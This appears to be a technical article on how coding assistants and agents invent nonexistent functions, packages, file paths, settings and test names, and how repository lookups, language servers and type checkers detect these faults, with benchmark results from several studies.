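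Missing context is a separate cause, because a model that can use a project's functions correctly may still not have seen the relevant file. Zhang and colleagues added related code from the repository to the prompt, and all six of their older models improved, though Lee, Song and colleagues call the reduction in hallucinations modest. Shan and colleagues got a stronger result more recently. In a controlled test, agents corrected 95% of the faulty actions when the team's tool reported exactly what was missing. But a warning about a specific mistake helps a model more than getting the right file in advance, because it also shows the model where to look.

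The last explanation, from Kalai and colleagues and described earlier, is that models are rewarded for guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If abstaining earned *r* points, guessing would be better only when *p* was greater than *r*.

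*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward that models received during training for declining to answer. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The same benefit may be harder to get in code, because a function call has no natural place for "I don't know".

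In 19% of the hallucinations in *Refusing the Impossible*, the model wrote the code but included a warning that something might not exist or that the task might be impossible, so ignorance alone can't explain those cases.

The same study's results fit the earlier point from Kalai and colleagues that some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. The hallucination rate for impossible tasks, such as those that contradict a theorem, fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest models. For requests involving plausible but nonexistent packages, functions and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. No general rule shows whether somebody has published a package under a particular name, whereas a theorem rules out a whole class of programs. All 17 models had openly available weights, so the rates may differ for leading commercial models.

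### Presupposed statements and three verdicts

The causes matter for prevention, but a check can ignore them. It needs only a list of what the output takes for granted. Shan and colleagues put this formally for an agent's actions. Let φ(*a*) be the set of statements that an action *a* presupposes about its surroundings *s*. The false ones form the set

H(*a*, *s*) = {*p* in φ(*a*) : a lookup in *s* finds *p* false}

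and the action is at fault if this set contains anything. The same definition works for a finished file. `send_invoice.py` and its `requirements.txt` presuppose at least these statements, with the verdicts for a moment when PyPI isn't responding:

| Presupposed statement | Source of truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a file `billing/customers.py` | The repository | Exists |
| That file provides `get_invoice_email` | The repository | Absent |
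| There is a package called `example-invoice-mailer` | PyPI | Unknown |

The output fails if any verdict is "absent" and passes if every verdict is "exists". Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give nearly the same rule for language models in general. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated source of truth. In one of their examples, an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They don't count a claim as a hallucination if its truth is unknown.

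When a check can't determine whether a reference exists, passing it has the drawback already described for registry outages, and treating it as absent would reject sound code. This can happen even when every service is working. For example, the Python expression `getattr(customers, name)` fetches whichever function `name` specifies. If that value comes from a settings file on the customer's server, the code alone doesn't show whether the function exists, and trying again later won't help as it would with an outage.

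A record of results also has to distinguish between finding nothing and not checking. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes an agent that reads a repository and lists what it contains. The agent reports an empty list if it checked and found nothing, and leaves the field out if it did not check.

*StateMirror* lets a statement pass if the lookup can't decide whether it's true, but records the uncertainty. If the tool can't work out a value from the code, such as a file path that depends on user input, it leaves the statement out, so the lookup never checks it. In tests by Shan and colleagues, the tool missed 390 faulty actions. About three-quarters of the misses happened while it was working out what the action presupposed, and only 13 came from the lookup.

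## Checking files, functions and settings against the codebase

A check against the codebase first identifies what the output refers to, then looks up each reference. Most of StateMirror's misses came from the first step, so that step needs at least as much care as the second.

Suppose the assistant's next job in the billing application is to write reminders for unpaid invoices. It creates two files and then runs a test:

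```
billing/schedule.py
def is_overdue(invoice):
    return invoice.days_late > 30

billing/reminder.py
import os
from billing.customers import find_billing_contact
from billing.documents import format_invoice
from billing.schedule import is_overdue

def build_reminder(invoice):
    if not is_overdue(invoice):
        return None
    to = find_billing_contact(client_id=invoice.customer_id)
    sender = os.environ["REMINDER_SENDER"]
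    opening = open("templates/reminder.txt").read()
    return sender, to, opening + format_invoice(invoice)

Command
pytest tests/test_invoice.py::test_overdue
```

Both files parse. The project has a `billing/documents.py`, but its function for turning an invoice into text is `render_invoice`. No file in the project contains a `format_invoice`.

### From a change to a list of verdicts

The check applies the whole change to a copy of the repository, so that `billing/schedule.py` exists when it looks for `is_overdue`. It then parses the changed files and collects references from their syntax trees: imports, calls, attributes such as `invoice.customer_id`, and any text passed to a function that opens a file or reads a setting. It leaves out names that each file defines, such as `to`.

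| Reference | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `is_overdue` | A function in the new `billing/schedule.py` | Exists |
| `find_billing_contact` | A function in `billing/customers.py` | Exists |
| The argument `client_id` | A single parameter, `customer_id` | Absent |
| `format_invoice` | `load_invoice` and `render_invoice` | Absent |
| `invoice.customer_id` | No statement of what type `invoice` has | Unknown |
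| `templates/reminder.txt` | A file of that name, but in `billing/templates` | Absent |
| `REMINDER_SENDER` | No mention in the project's settings files | Unknown |
| `test_overdue` | A test file without that test | Absent |

A parser is a better tool than a language model for collecting the references. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to list the project functions a piece of code depends on. According to the paper, the model may invent functions, or list `match` from Python's standard library as if it belonged to the project, so the system searches the repository for each name and discards those it can't find. Matching on the name alone is a weak test, because an invented `format_invoice` would pass if an unrelated folder happened to contain a function with that name.

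The check resolves the import properly by turning `billing.documents` into a path. In Python, that path can be the file `billing/documents.py` or a folder `billing/documents`, and the code may be inside a folder such as `src` that isn't part of the module's name. One agent in the study by Shan and colleagues imported `textual.src` in a project that kept its code in `src/textual`.

The check then lists every name the module offers, including constants and names that the module imports. If `billing/__init__.py` contains `from .documents import render_invoice`, then `from billing import render_invoice` works, even though the definition is in another file. A check that searched only for definitions would wrongly flag this re-export. StateMirror follows common forms of re-export, so it could identify `from dvc import DVC` as a mistake, because the package `dvc` existed but its `__init__.py` neither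 defined nor imported `DVC`.

By default, StateMirror checks only what the action and the scripts it runs import directly. Following imports further catches few extra faults and raises at least as many extra false alarms. On a benchmark of 2,508 actions, checking the project modules that the directly imported modules import caught 5 more faults and raised 5 more false alarms. Going one level deeper caught 8 more faults than the default and raised 11 more false alarms.

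Methods and attributes are harder to verify than imports because the check must first determine the object's type. If the function began with `def build_reminder(invoice: Invoice)`, the check could look for `customer_id` in the class `Invoice` and the classes it inherits from. Without that annotation, it would have to trace every call to `build_reminder`.

When the check finds the function being called, it matches the call's arguments to the function's parameters. It looks for names the function doesn't accept, too many values, and required parameters with no value. `client_id` fails this comparison. A Python function with a `**kwargs` parameter accepts any argument name, so its definition line doesn't show whether the name is right.

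References can also break in files the change didn't touch. If the assistant renames `render_invoice`, the check has to find every file that still uses the old name. Text search is a poor way to do this. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list all the places that call a given function in Requests, a Python library. With text search, 76% of the places it listed were real calls. The rest were comments, quoted text and other functions with the same name. With a language server, every place it listed was a real call. For the function `parseAccept` in a different project, that share was only 7% with text search. But the agent found only about two-thirds of the real calls with either tool, which Xu attributes to a lack of thoroughness. An output check should therefore run this search itself and not leave it to the agent.

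### What to tell the model

A useful message names the fault and lists what does exist:

```
kind:     missing symbol
where:    billing/reminder.py, line 3
problem:  billing/documents.py has no format_invoice
it has:   load_invoice(number), render_invoice(invoice)
closest:  render_invoice(invoice)
```

The last line comes from comparing spellings. Python's `difflib` library gives `format_invoice` and `render_invoice` a similarity of 0.64 out of 1, just above its default cut-off of 0.6. This would not have helped with the import in `send_invoice.py`, because `get_invoice_email` and `find_billing_contact` score only 0.27. The full list of names helps in that case, if the module is small enough to list.

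The list may also keep an agent from guessing again. In the controlled repair test by Shan and colleagues, five of 100 attempts failed, four of them because an agent replaced the missing name with a similar one that the package didn't offer either. Another seven replacements fixed the original fault but introduced a new one.

A close match is only a suggestion. `render_invoice` might return a PDF instead of text, and then adding its output to the end of a letter would fail. The model should read the function before using it, and the check shouldn't rename anything by itself.

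### File paths, settings and test names

A relative path depends on the working directory, the folder from which the program runs. The billing application starts in the project's main folder, so `templates/reminder.txt` points to a folder that doesn't exist there. The same line would work if the program started inside `billing`. The check has to track the agent's current folder and any command that changes it. If the agent runs `python reproduce.py`, Shan and colleagues' tool looks for that script in the current folder, then reads it and checks the references inside.

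Checking environment variables requires searching several files. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a detector that finds places where code reads a variable without supplying a default, testing for the variable first or handling the error. One such read is `os.environ["REMINDER_SENDER"]`, which stops a Python program if the variable is missing. The detector then compares the names of these variables with those in the project's settings files, such as `.env.example` and the Docker configuration.

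Mothukuri and Parizi treat a variable as a failure if its name appears in none of these files. That is too strict for many companies, which set their live variables in a hosting service and keep them out of the repository. "Unknown" is the safer result unless the project has a rule that every variable must appear in one of the files.

A test run can appear to succeed even when the test name is invented. pytest, the usual test runner for Python, reports an error if `test_overdue` doesn't exist, but Go's test command prints that there were no tests to run and exits with the same status as if everything had passed. An agent that checks only the exit status would treat its change as working.

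### Language servers

Language servers already look up functions and imports, so few developers need to write that lookup themselves. Microsoft introduced the Language Server Protocol so that each programming language would need one analysis program instead of a separate plug-in for every editor. The server can find a name's definition, list everything that uses it, and send the editor errors and warnings as the programmer types (*LSPRAG*, 2025). *ReCodeAgent* (2026), which translates whole repositories into another programming language, gives its agents these features as tools.

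Each such error or warning, called a diagnostic in the protocol, contains a position in the file, a severity and a message. For `billing/reminder.py`, the Python language server Pyright would report `"format_invoice" is unknown import symbol` on line 3 and would also flag `client_id`. It would not report the missing template, the undeclared variable or the invented test, because a language server treats those as just text.

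According to its documentation, Go's language server, gopls, finds errors by reading, parsing and type-checking code much as the compiler does, but without producing a program. Running the real compiler after every edit would be too slow. Gopls updates the errors in open files within tens of milliseconds but usually waits about a second before it rechecks the rest of the project. A check that reads the results too soon after an edit can therefore miss errors that the edit caused in other files.

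Coding agents handle this delay differently. Nous Research's agent Hermes waits for the language server after a write only if the whole step stays under about 80 milliseconds. It passes later results to the model with the next tool result. If the model tries to finish while a check is still running, Hermes waits up to five seconds. If the server hasn't finished in time, Hermes records "no data".

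Kiro reports that its agent gets diagnostics in under 35 milliseconds. The agent ran 29% fewer commands after Kiro added them, though that figure compares several days of use before and after the release, not randomly chosen groups. In one of Kiro's examples, a diagnostic exposed an invented property called `itemAge`.

Language servers vary in quality. Xu had to replace one Python server partway through the study because it found too few references to serve as an answer key. Some can also fail silently. Nous Research warns that the Bash server relies on a separate program and, if that program is missing, starts normally but never reports an error.

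Automatic repairs need care too. When Go code calls a function that doesn't exist, gopls offers to create a placeholder that crashes the program when called. This helps a programmer who plans to write the function next. But if an agent accepts the offer for an invented function, the project compiles and the problem doesn't show up until the program reaches the call and crashes.

### How StateMirror performed

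The largest test of repository lookup so far comes from Shan and colleagues. They first analyzed 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent on real bug reports. Of the 120,801 actions, 9,595 (7.9%) were based on a false assumption about the agent's environment. Most of these involved files or Python names, and most of the rest were badly formed tool commands. At least one such action occurred in 47% of failed runs and 32% of successful ones.

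The models behind these runs are old. *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, by the cloud company Nebius, describes how the company made the recordings. It used open-weight models, which in later rounds were mostly versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B that it had trained further on earlier runs. A model trained on the recordings solved only 19% of a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of checked bug reports. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

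To test how well StateMirror detects invalid actions, Shan and colleagues labelled 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agents and found 1,401 of them invalid. They compared StateMirror with three language-model judges, a linter, and a version of StateMirror that flagged every action for which it had extracted an assumption, without checking the repository.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Median time |
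|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94% | 72% | 1.5 ms |
| StateMirror without the repository | 58% | 98% | 0.75 ms |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 77% | 45% | 16.8 s |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 69% | 53% | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 64% | 54% | 14.5 s |
| Linter | 21% | 2.5% | 0.004 ms |

The version without the repository had a precision of 58%, hardly better than the 56% that flagging every action in the benchmark would have given. The judges saw the action and a condensed description of the repository, but they couldn't search the repository itself. A judge with search tools would probably do better, though it would take even longer. StateMirror used no tokens and finished within 307 milliseconds on 95% of the actions, although the slowest took 11.7 seconds.

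StateMirror caught 80% of the missing names inside modules, 74% of the wrong paths and 70% of the bad imports. It caught only one of 13 faults that involved the wider environment.

### Precision in ordinary use

More than half of the benchmark's actions were invalid, compared with 7.9% in the recorded runs. StateMirror wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 sound actions, or 5.8%. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same at the lower share, the formula for precision would give

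(0.079 × 0.722) / (0.079 × 0.722 + 0.921 × 0.058) ≈ 0.52

so only about half of its alarms would be correct.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the sound actions in the benchmark were unusual. Shan and colleagues searched the runs for error messages and other signs of failure, which gave them 2,687 candidates. They removed 179, mostly because what the action assumed did exist, and labelled the rest. The 1,107 sound actions therefore looked like failures but had some other cause. An agent's routine commands should be easier to judge. Even within the benchmark, the false-alarm rate varied from 2% for one agent to 12% for another.

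A live test supports this reading. StateMirror monitored SWE-agent on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and issued 50 warnings in 3,829 actions. In 46 cases the action then failed immediately, so precision was at least 92%. That leaves at most four false alarms in about 3,800 actions, a rate of roughly 0.1%, far below 5.8%. The test didn't measure recall, because nobody searched the remaining actions for faults StateMirror missed.

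Shan and colleagues then reran the tasks that had triggered a warning and let StateMirror block the faulty action. It blocked 46 actions, and the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of those cases.

Blocking saved time but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In 475 runs with the model Qwen3.8, StateMirror found a fault it could act on in 79. The group replayed each of those runs up to the fault, then let the agent continue with blocking switched on. The agent took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens than in the original runs, but it solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. Since five out of six runs had no such fault, blocking would save about 2% of tokens across all 475 if the runs were of similar size.

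### The Patchwork study

Mothukuri and Parizi examined whether the usual tools would have caught such faults. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60 tasks from ten open-source Python and TypeScript projects, with varying amounts of the project's code in the prompt. Their new software found 67 faults in how the 336 resulting pieces of code fitted the projects. Type checkers caught two of these faults, while the projects' tests, security scanners and a set of text patterns caught none.

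Many of the 67 were not invented references. The largest group, with 29, covers missing files and data fields but also functions that sometimes fail to return the value they should. Another 18 were mismatches between files, such as the same component registered twice. The other 20 were 12 undeclared settings, 3 missing packages, 3 bad calls and 2 names that didn't resolve. Manual review confirmed all 20.

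Even the last eight findings may overstate the number of inventions. The software looks for bad calls and unresolved names partly by checking whether they involve a package it has already found to be missing, so it can count one invented package three times. The spread of the eight findings across prompts fits this explanation. The study is therefore better evidence about settings than about invented functions.

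The comparison is also somewhat unfair to type checkers, because Mothukuri and Parizi didn't install the projects' dependencies. They reason that installing them would have exposed at most the three missing packages. But a type checker uses installed packages to determine what their functions accept and return, so it would probably have caught a few more faults in a normal setup. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

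Strict type checking can miss undeclared settings. One web application, which its developer built with AI tools and published on GitHub, passed even though it read four variables that appeared in none of its settings files. TypeScript accepts any name for such a variable, and the value is `undefined` if the variable is missing.

That application was one of 43 AI-written projects the software also examined. The software reported 1,152 faults in 35 of them, including 474 package problems and 148 undeclared settings. The package figure is doubtful because the software assumes a Python package has the same name in an `import` line as on PyPI. It would raise a false alarm for a project that imports `yaml` and correctly lists the package as `PyYAML`. Some of the 474 are real packages that the developer forgot to declare. Mothukuri and Parizi give precision figures only for the 336 controlled results.

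### Why these faults need a lookup

Checking references against the codebase is useful because an invented name looks plausible, nothing in the output shows that it is wrong, and it is easy to look up whether the name exists.

There is good evidence that the invented names are plausible. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to add a function to jansson, a C library for JSON, that returns the number of elements in an object. GPT-4o and Ministral3, from different companies, both called `hashtable_size`, which the project doesn't have. Qwen3-Coder used a nonexistent field called `entries`. The correct code reads a field called `size`. A reviewer who didn't know the project well would have no reason to question either invented name.

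A check that reads only the generated file can't reliably tell whether the functions the file calls exist. Suppose two copies of the billing application differ only in whether the function is named `format_invoice` or `render_invoice`, and the assistant writes the same `billing/reminder.py` for both. The file is right in one copy and wrong in the other, but the check must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. Such a check could guess more accurately by learning which names are more likely to be real, but it would still be guessing.

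The lookup takes little work because the repository is on the same machine and, for ordinary code, contains everything the check needs. Most other bugs can't be found this way. Suppose the company's contracts allow 14 days for payment, so the 30 in `is_overdue` is wrong. As with an invented name, the output alone doesn't reveal the fault, but a list of the repository's names wouldn't reveal it either.

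Showing the model the right file beforehand helps, but the lookup is still necessary. Chong and colleagues gave the models in their study the full source file with each task. In one task, GPT-4o still used a field called `head` that isn't in the definition in that file. Files can also change after an agent reads them. *CORVUS* (2026) points out that most agents keep every old copy of a file in their context, and that outdated copies mislead later edits. With Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads were repeats, partly because the agent needed to see what had changed.

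In a language like C, the compiler or its language server is the right tool for checking functions and variables. The code that Chong and colleagues collected for 212 small changes contained 31 undeclared names from GPT-4o, 50 from Ministral3 and 20 from Qwen3-Coder, and a compiler rejects every one. But Python and JavaScript look up most names only when the program reaches the line, so a project in those languages needs a separate tool such as a type checker. The Patchwork results show that even a strict type checker doesn't check settings, and for the same reason it doesn't check file paths or test names.

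Agents often discover these mistakes when they run the code. This is a better objection to checking for them, and it is presumably why blocking the mistakes didn't raise the number of solved tasks. But in the recorded runs, agents that recovered from such a mistake needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30% of cases, the agent never successfully returned to what it had been trying to do.

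Running the code also finds only the mistakes in lines that execute. Suppose the assistant had written `import billing.documents` and called `billing.documents.format_invoice(invoice)` on the last line of the function. Python would load the file without an error, and every test with a recent invoice would pass, because the function returns early unless the invoice is overdue. The code would first fail when a customer was more than 30 days late. Code from a chatbot may not run at all before somebody copies it into a project.

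### Dynamic code and generated files

Most false alarms come from things that exist when the program runs but not in the files that the check reads. Django, a Python web framework, adds an attribute called `objects` to every class that represents a database table. A check that looks only at the developer's `Invoice` class would report `Invoice.objects` as missing. Pyright and other general tools need extra information about Django to avoid this error.

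A Python module can contain a function called `__getattr__`, which Python calls when code looks up a name the module doesn't have. If `billing/documents.py` had one, `format_invoice` might work without appearing anywhere in the project. A check should report a name as absent only if the module has no such function and doesn't import everything from another module that the check can't read. Otherwise it should report "unknown".

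Generated files cause a similar problem. Some projects describe their data in a file such as `invoice.proto`, and the build generates `invoice_pb2.py` from it. Many teams leave the generated file out of the repository, so a check on a fresh copy would flag every import of it. The simplest remedy is to build the project before checking it. If that takes too long, the developer can list patterns of generated names for the check to skip, but the check will then miss invented names that match those patterns.

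Code may also deliberately refer to something that might be missing. For example, programs often try to import a fast version of a library and fall back to a slower one if the import fails. A check should ignore a missing name if the code handles its absence, as the detector for environment variables does. StateMirror also raised false alarms on text that merely resembled a path, which is a reason to check only text that the code passes to a function that uses files.

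Checkers that are cautious about dynamic code miss more faults. On faults from successful runs, StateMirror had 99% precision but 53% recall, mainly because many of the faults involved temporary files or attributes that exist only at run time. It caught 79% of the faults from execution errors that a static lookup could in principle have found.

How a check responds can depend on how certain its verdict is. In its blocking mode, StateMirror stops an action only if something essential to it is missing, such as a script to run or a file to read. It lets an agent run an existing test file whose dependencies are missing, because the purpose of the run may be to see the resulting error.

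## Checking calls to third-party libraries

The billing application also calls code that the company didn't write. Suppose it starts to invoice in several currencies, and the assistant adds a function that downloads exchange rates with Requests, a popular Python library:

```
import requests

def get_rates(url):
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10, retries=3).json()
```

The library, the function `get` and the argument `timeout` are all real, but `get` has no argument called `retries`, so the program crashes when it reaches this line. A check can find the fault by looking up the definition of `get`, as it does for the project's own functions. But a library has many releases, so the check needs the definition from the release installed where the code will run.

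A call that is correct in one release of a library can be wrong in the next. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) gives the example of `flask.json.load(file, app=app)`, which is now wrong because Flask, a web framework, removed the `app` argument. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy over nine or ten versions each. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the functions appeared, disappeared or changed their arguments.

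The check must first establish which version of the library the code uses. A model often chooses the version itself, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), which examines whether that choice is secure and installable. Most research assumes that somebody has already chosen the version. The check also has to run in the right environment. When Pyrefly, a type checker from Meta, can't find an import, the problem is usually the environment rather than the code, according to its documentation.

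### Stubs, source code and documentation

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and reports uses that don't fit, without running the code. For libraries, it often relies on type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions, arguments and types but leave out the code that implements them. The shared project typeshed collects stubs for Python's standard library and for packages that have no type information of their own.

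The `retries` argument shows why the choice of source matters:

| Source | What it gives for `requests.get` | Verdict on `retries` |
|---|---|---|
| Installed code | `get(url, params=None, **kwargs)`, which passes any extra arguments to another function | Unknown, unless the check follows the arguments to that function |
| Introspection (asking Python for the signature after importing the library) | The same signature | Unknown |
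| Type stub | A full list of arguments, with `timeout` but not `retries` | Absent |
| Documentation | A note that `get` takes the same optional arguments as `request`, which has its own list | Absent, if the check reads both entries |

With the stub, Pyright reports `No parameter named "retries"`, and Mypy, another widely used type checker, gives a similar message.

Outdated stubs can also cause incorrect results. Python's *Distributing type information* says that a checker should not read the real module if it finds a stub, so it uses the stub even when the installed code has changed. A separate stub package can specify which versions of the library it describes, but it doesn't have to. If a library has neither stubs nor its own type information, Mypy reports this and can't check calls to it. Pyright can infer missing types from the library's source code.

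Suppressing an error about a missing name can hide later errors. According to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*, mypy gives a missing name the type `Any`, which permits every operation, so it won't report errors in how the code uses that name afterwards.

Documentation also has gaps. PyTorch has had `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that the official documentation didn't list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. They counted a function as present only if the documentation listed it and introspection found it. In 3.4% of cases, they couldn't resolve a disagreement between the two sources.

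A type checker misses some arguments that a library no longer supports, even when everything is up to date. Flask's `load` now accepts any named argument and passes it to the JSON parser, so the checker accepts `app=app` and the call fails only when it runs.

### How much type checkers catch

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, by Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, is the most detailed test of such tools. It uses Python programs that six models wrote for three benchmarks: DS-1000 (1,000 data-science problems using 7 libraries), ODEX (945 problems, 79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems, 139 libraries). The models, most of them old or very small, were Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B.

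The abstract reports that models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but that range is hard to match with the detailed results. There, 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 that involved such a feature, not the share of its responses. The three small models used nonexistent features in 5.4% to 22.2% of responses.

The group also counted outdated references and an uninstalled package as "imaginary". `tf.Session` existed until TensorFlow 2, scikit-learn used to include `sklearn.externals.joblib`, and `numpy_indexed` is a real package that wasn't installed in the test environment. Another of the group's examples, the argument `suffixes` in a call to pandas' `DataFrame`, is invented, since that argument belongs to a different function.

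Miranda-Pena and colleagues compared four detectors. Two were Mypy and Pyright. The third was a grammar built automatically from the libraries' built-in documentation, which requires, for example, that `np.` be followed by a name that NumPy offers. The last was a language model, o3-mini, which had to judge whether the program would run. The table gives recall on nonexistent features, from the lowest model to the highest:

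| Detector | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% | 2.5 s |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% | 1 s |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% | 2.5 s |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% | 4 s |

Pyright did best on programs by the three larger models. Its recall for these on DS-1000 was 75% to 85%, compared with less than 30% for o3-mini. On programs by Gemma and Granite, o3-mini often did better, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes. The grammar missed most faults because it only detects a library by its name or usual abbreviation. For example, it missed the invented argument in `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly.

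### Precision, and alarms for the wrong reason

Precision on nonexistent features was 100% in all cases but one, where it was 98%. Pyright's precision on errors of all kinds ranged from 28% to 95%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The figures for nonexistent features seem to cover only programs that used one, so there were hardly any working programs to flag by mistake. The figures for all errors include programs that ran correctly, and type checkers flag many of those, for example because a stub describes a function too narrowly. Precision also depends on the share of faulty programs. On DS-1000, Pyright's precision was 95% for Granite's programs, about two-thirds of which crashed, and 50% for GPT-4's, 23% of which crashed.

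An alarm on a faulty program can also be about something else. Miranda-Pena and colleagues went through 200 failures from each benchmark by hand and recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the alarm identified the actual fault, and whether any static analysis could plausibly have found it:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
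|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, only about a fifth of the alarms were about the real problem. That matters little if the check just rejects the program, but a model that tries to repair the code from the message will usually work on the wrong line.

### What lies beyond the ceiling

The last column shows the paper's upper limit for static analysis, 48.5% to 77%. Current tools perform well below this limit, mainly because they fail to follow types as data moves through a program. For example, some pandas operations return a different type depending on how many columns they receive. Stubs also leave out details. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its stub doesn't specify this, so the checkers accepted a list of pairs.

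Other failures depend on data that the checker has no access to. It can't detect whether filtering a table will leave it empty, or whether a column mixes numbers with text. In the sample, 6% to 9% of failures were of this kind.

Most of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmarks. Some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "dataset" without specifying whether the program will receive a pandas table or a NumPy array, and a program written for the wrong one crashes. Unclear requests like this caused 34% of the BigCodeBench failures and 37% of those on ODEX, but only 1% on DS-1000, whose prompts are longer. Other failures came from broken tests, or from tests that accept only one of several valid ways to use a library.

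None of these is an invented reference, so the ceiling is probably too low for invented references alone. Excluding unclear requests and test problems, the causes classed as detectable in the paper account for 84% to 89% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

### Repair

Miranda-Pena and colleagues then gave o3-mini the faulty programs to repair, with or without a type checker's output. With Pyright's output, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without a tool, o3-mini did slightly better: 85.3% ran and 49.3% passed. On ODEX, o3-mini repaired the three larger models' programs slightly better with Pyright's output than without a tool.

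The paper concludes that errors involving nonexistent features are hard to repair. With Pyright, their share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 fell from 8.1% to 2.4%, but the share barely changed on BigCodeBench and often rose on ODEX. The share is a poor measure of repair, though, because it can rise while the number of these errors falls if repair removes other errors faster. Poor messages may also have limited repair. StateMirror's warnings identified exactly what was missing and usually led to a successful repair, whereas many of the type checkers' alarms in this paper were about something else.

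Constraining decoding with the grammar lowered the share of ODEX responses that used nonexistent features by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points for all three small models. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and the programs often passed fewer tests. In one case, when asked for a horizontal stem plot, the unconstrained model used `use_line_collection`, an argument that Matplotlib has removed. With the constraint, it used only real arguments but omitted `orientation`, which would have made the plot horizontal.

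### Newer models and deprecated functions

Current models invent fewer library functions, but they still make mistakes. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without tools or extended reasoning. In one task, a model had to fill in a missing call in real code, given the library version and a description of what the function does. These are the results for PyTorch functions that had changed between versions:

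| The model's answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The right function | 90.4% | 77.1% |
| A real function, but the wrong one | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| A function from another version | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| A function that never existed | 3.7% | 11.8% |

Looking up calls in the installed version of the library would catch the mistakes in the last two rows, which are less than half of GPT-5.5's total. It would miss calls to functions that exist but are the wrong choice. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) found such mistakes in everyday use as well, drawing on repository histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers. It counted 68 cases of a nonexistent function or attribute, 32 of wrong parameters, and 36 of a real function that didn't suit the task.

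Version confusion was more visible in the arguments. When GPT-5.5 had to list all the arguments of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 6.3% of the arguments it gave belonged to another version and 6.5% belonged to no version. When it wrote an ordinary call, the figures were 1.5% and 2.5%, perhaps because a call needs only the few arguments that the model has learned best.

Deprecated functions need a separate check, because they pass an existence check. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested methods for moving code to a new library version, on tasks where both a current function and a deprecated one would run. The method that did best under strict scoring succeeded on 50.0% of tasks, or 80.5% if deprecated calls counted as valid. Type checkers can recognise Python's marker for deprecated functions, but only if the library's developers or whoever wrote the stub added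 it. A warning is usually better than a block, since the code will run until an upgrade removes the function.

Libraries that change quickly cause the most trouble. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 generated files that used frameworks for building AI agents, such as LangChain, and found 228 import errors across 84 of them. In the largest group, 93 errors, the name was right but the path was wrong, such as importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models` after it had moved to `langchain_openai`. Only 28 errors were invented imports, and 11 were unused imports. More stable libraries would presumably produce far fewer errors.

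### Checking afterwards, documentation beforehand, or a trial run

An alternative to checking calls is to put the current documentation in the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries and eleven models, all trained before the changes. Of the programs that tried to use the new version of the function, 43% ran successfully when the prompt had only a short description of the change, and 66% did when it had the full documentation. GPT-4o mini sometimes ignored the documentation, calling NumPy's old `unique` when the task was to use the new `unique_values`. The models tested are old, so current ones may follow documentation more reliably.

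In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, naming only the version did not measurably improve accuracy for any model family, while describing the function raised it by 10 to 20 points. Part of that gain may have come from the description making clear which function the task needed. Documentation also helps only if it is fetched, and nothing prompts a model to fetch it if the model has no information that the function has changed.

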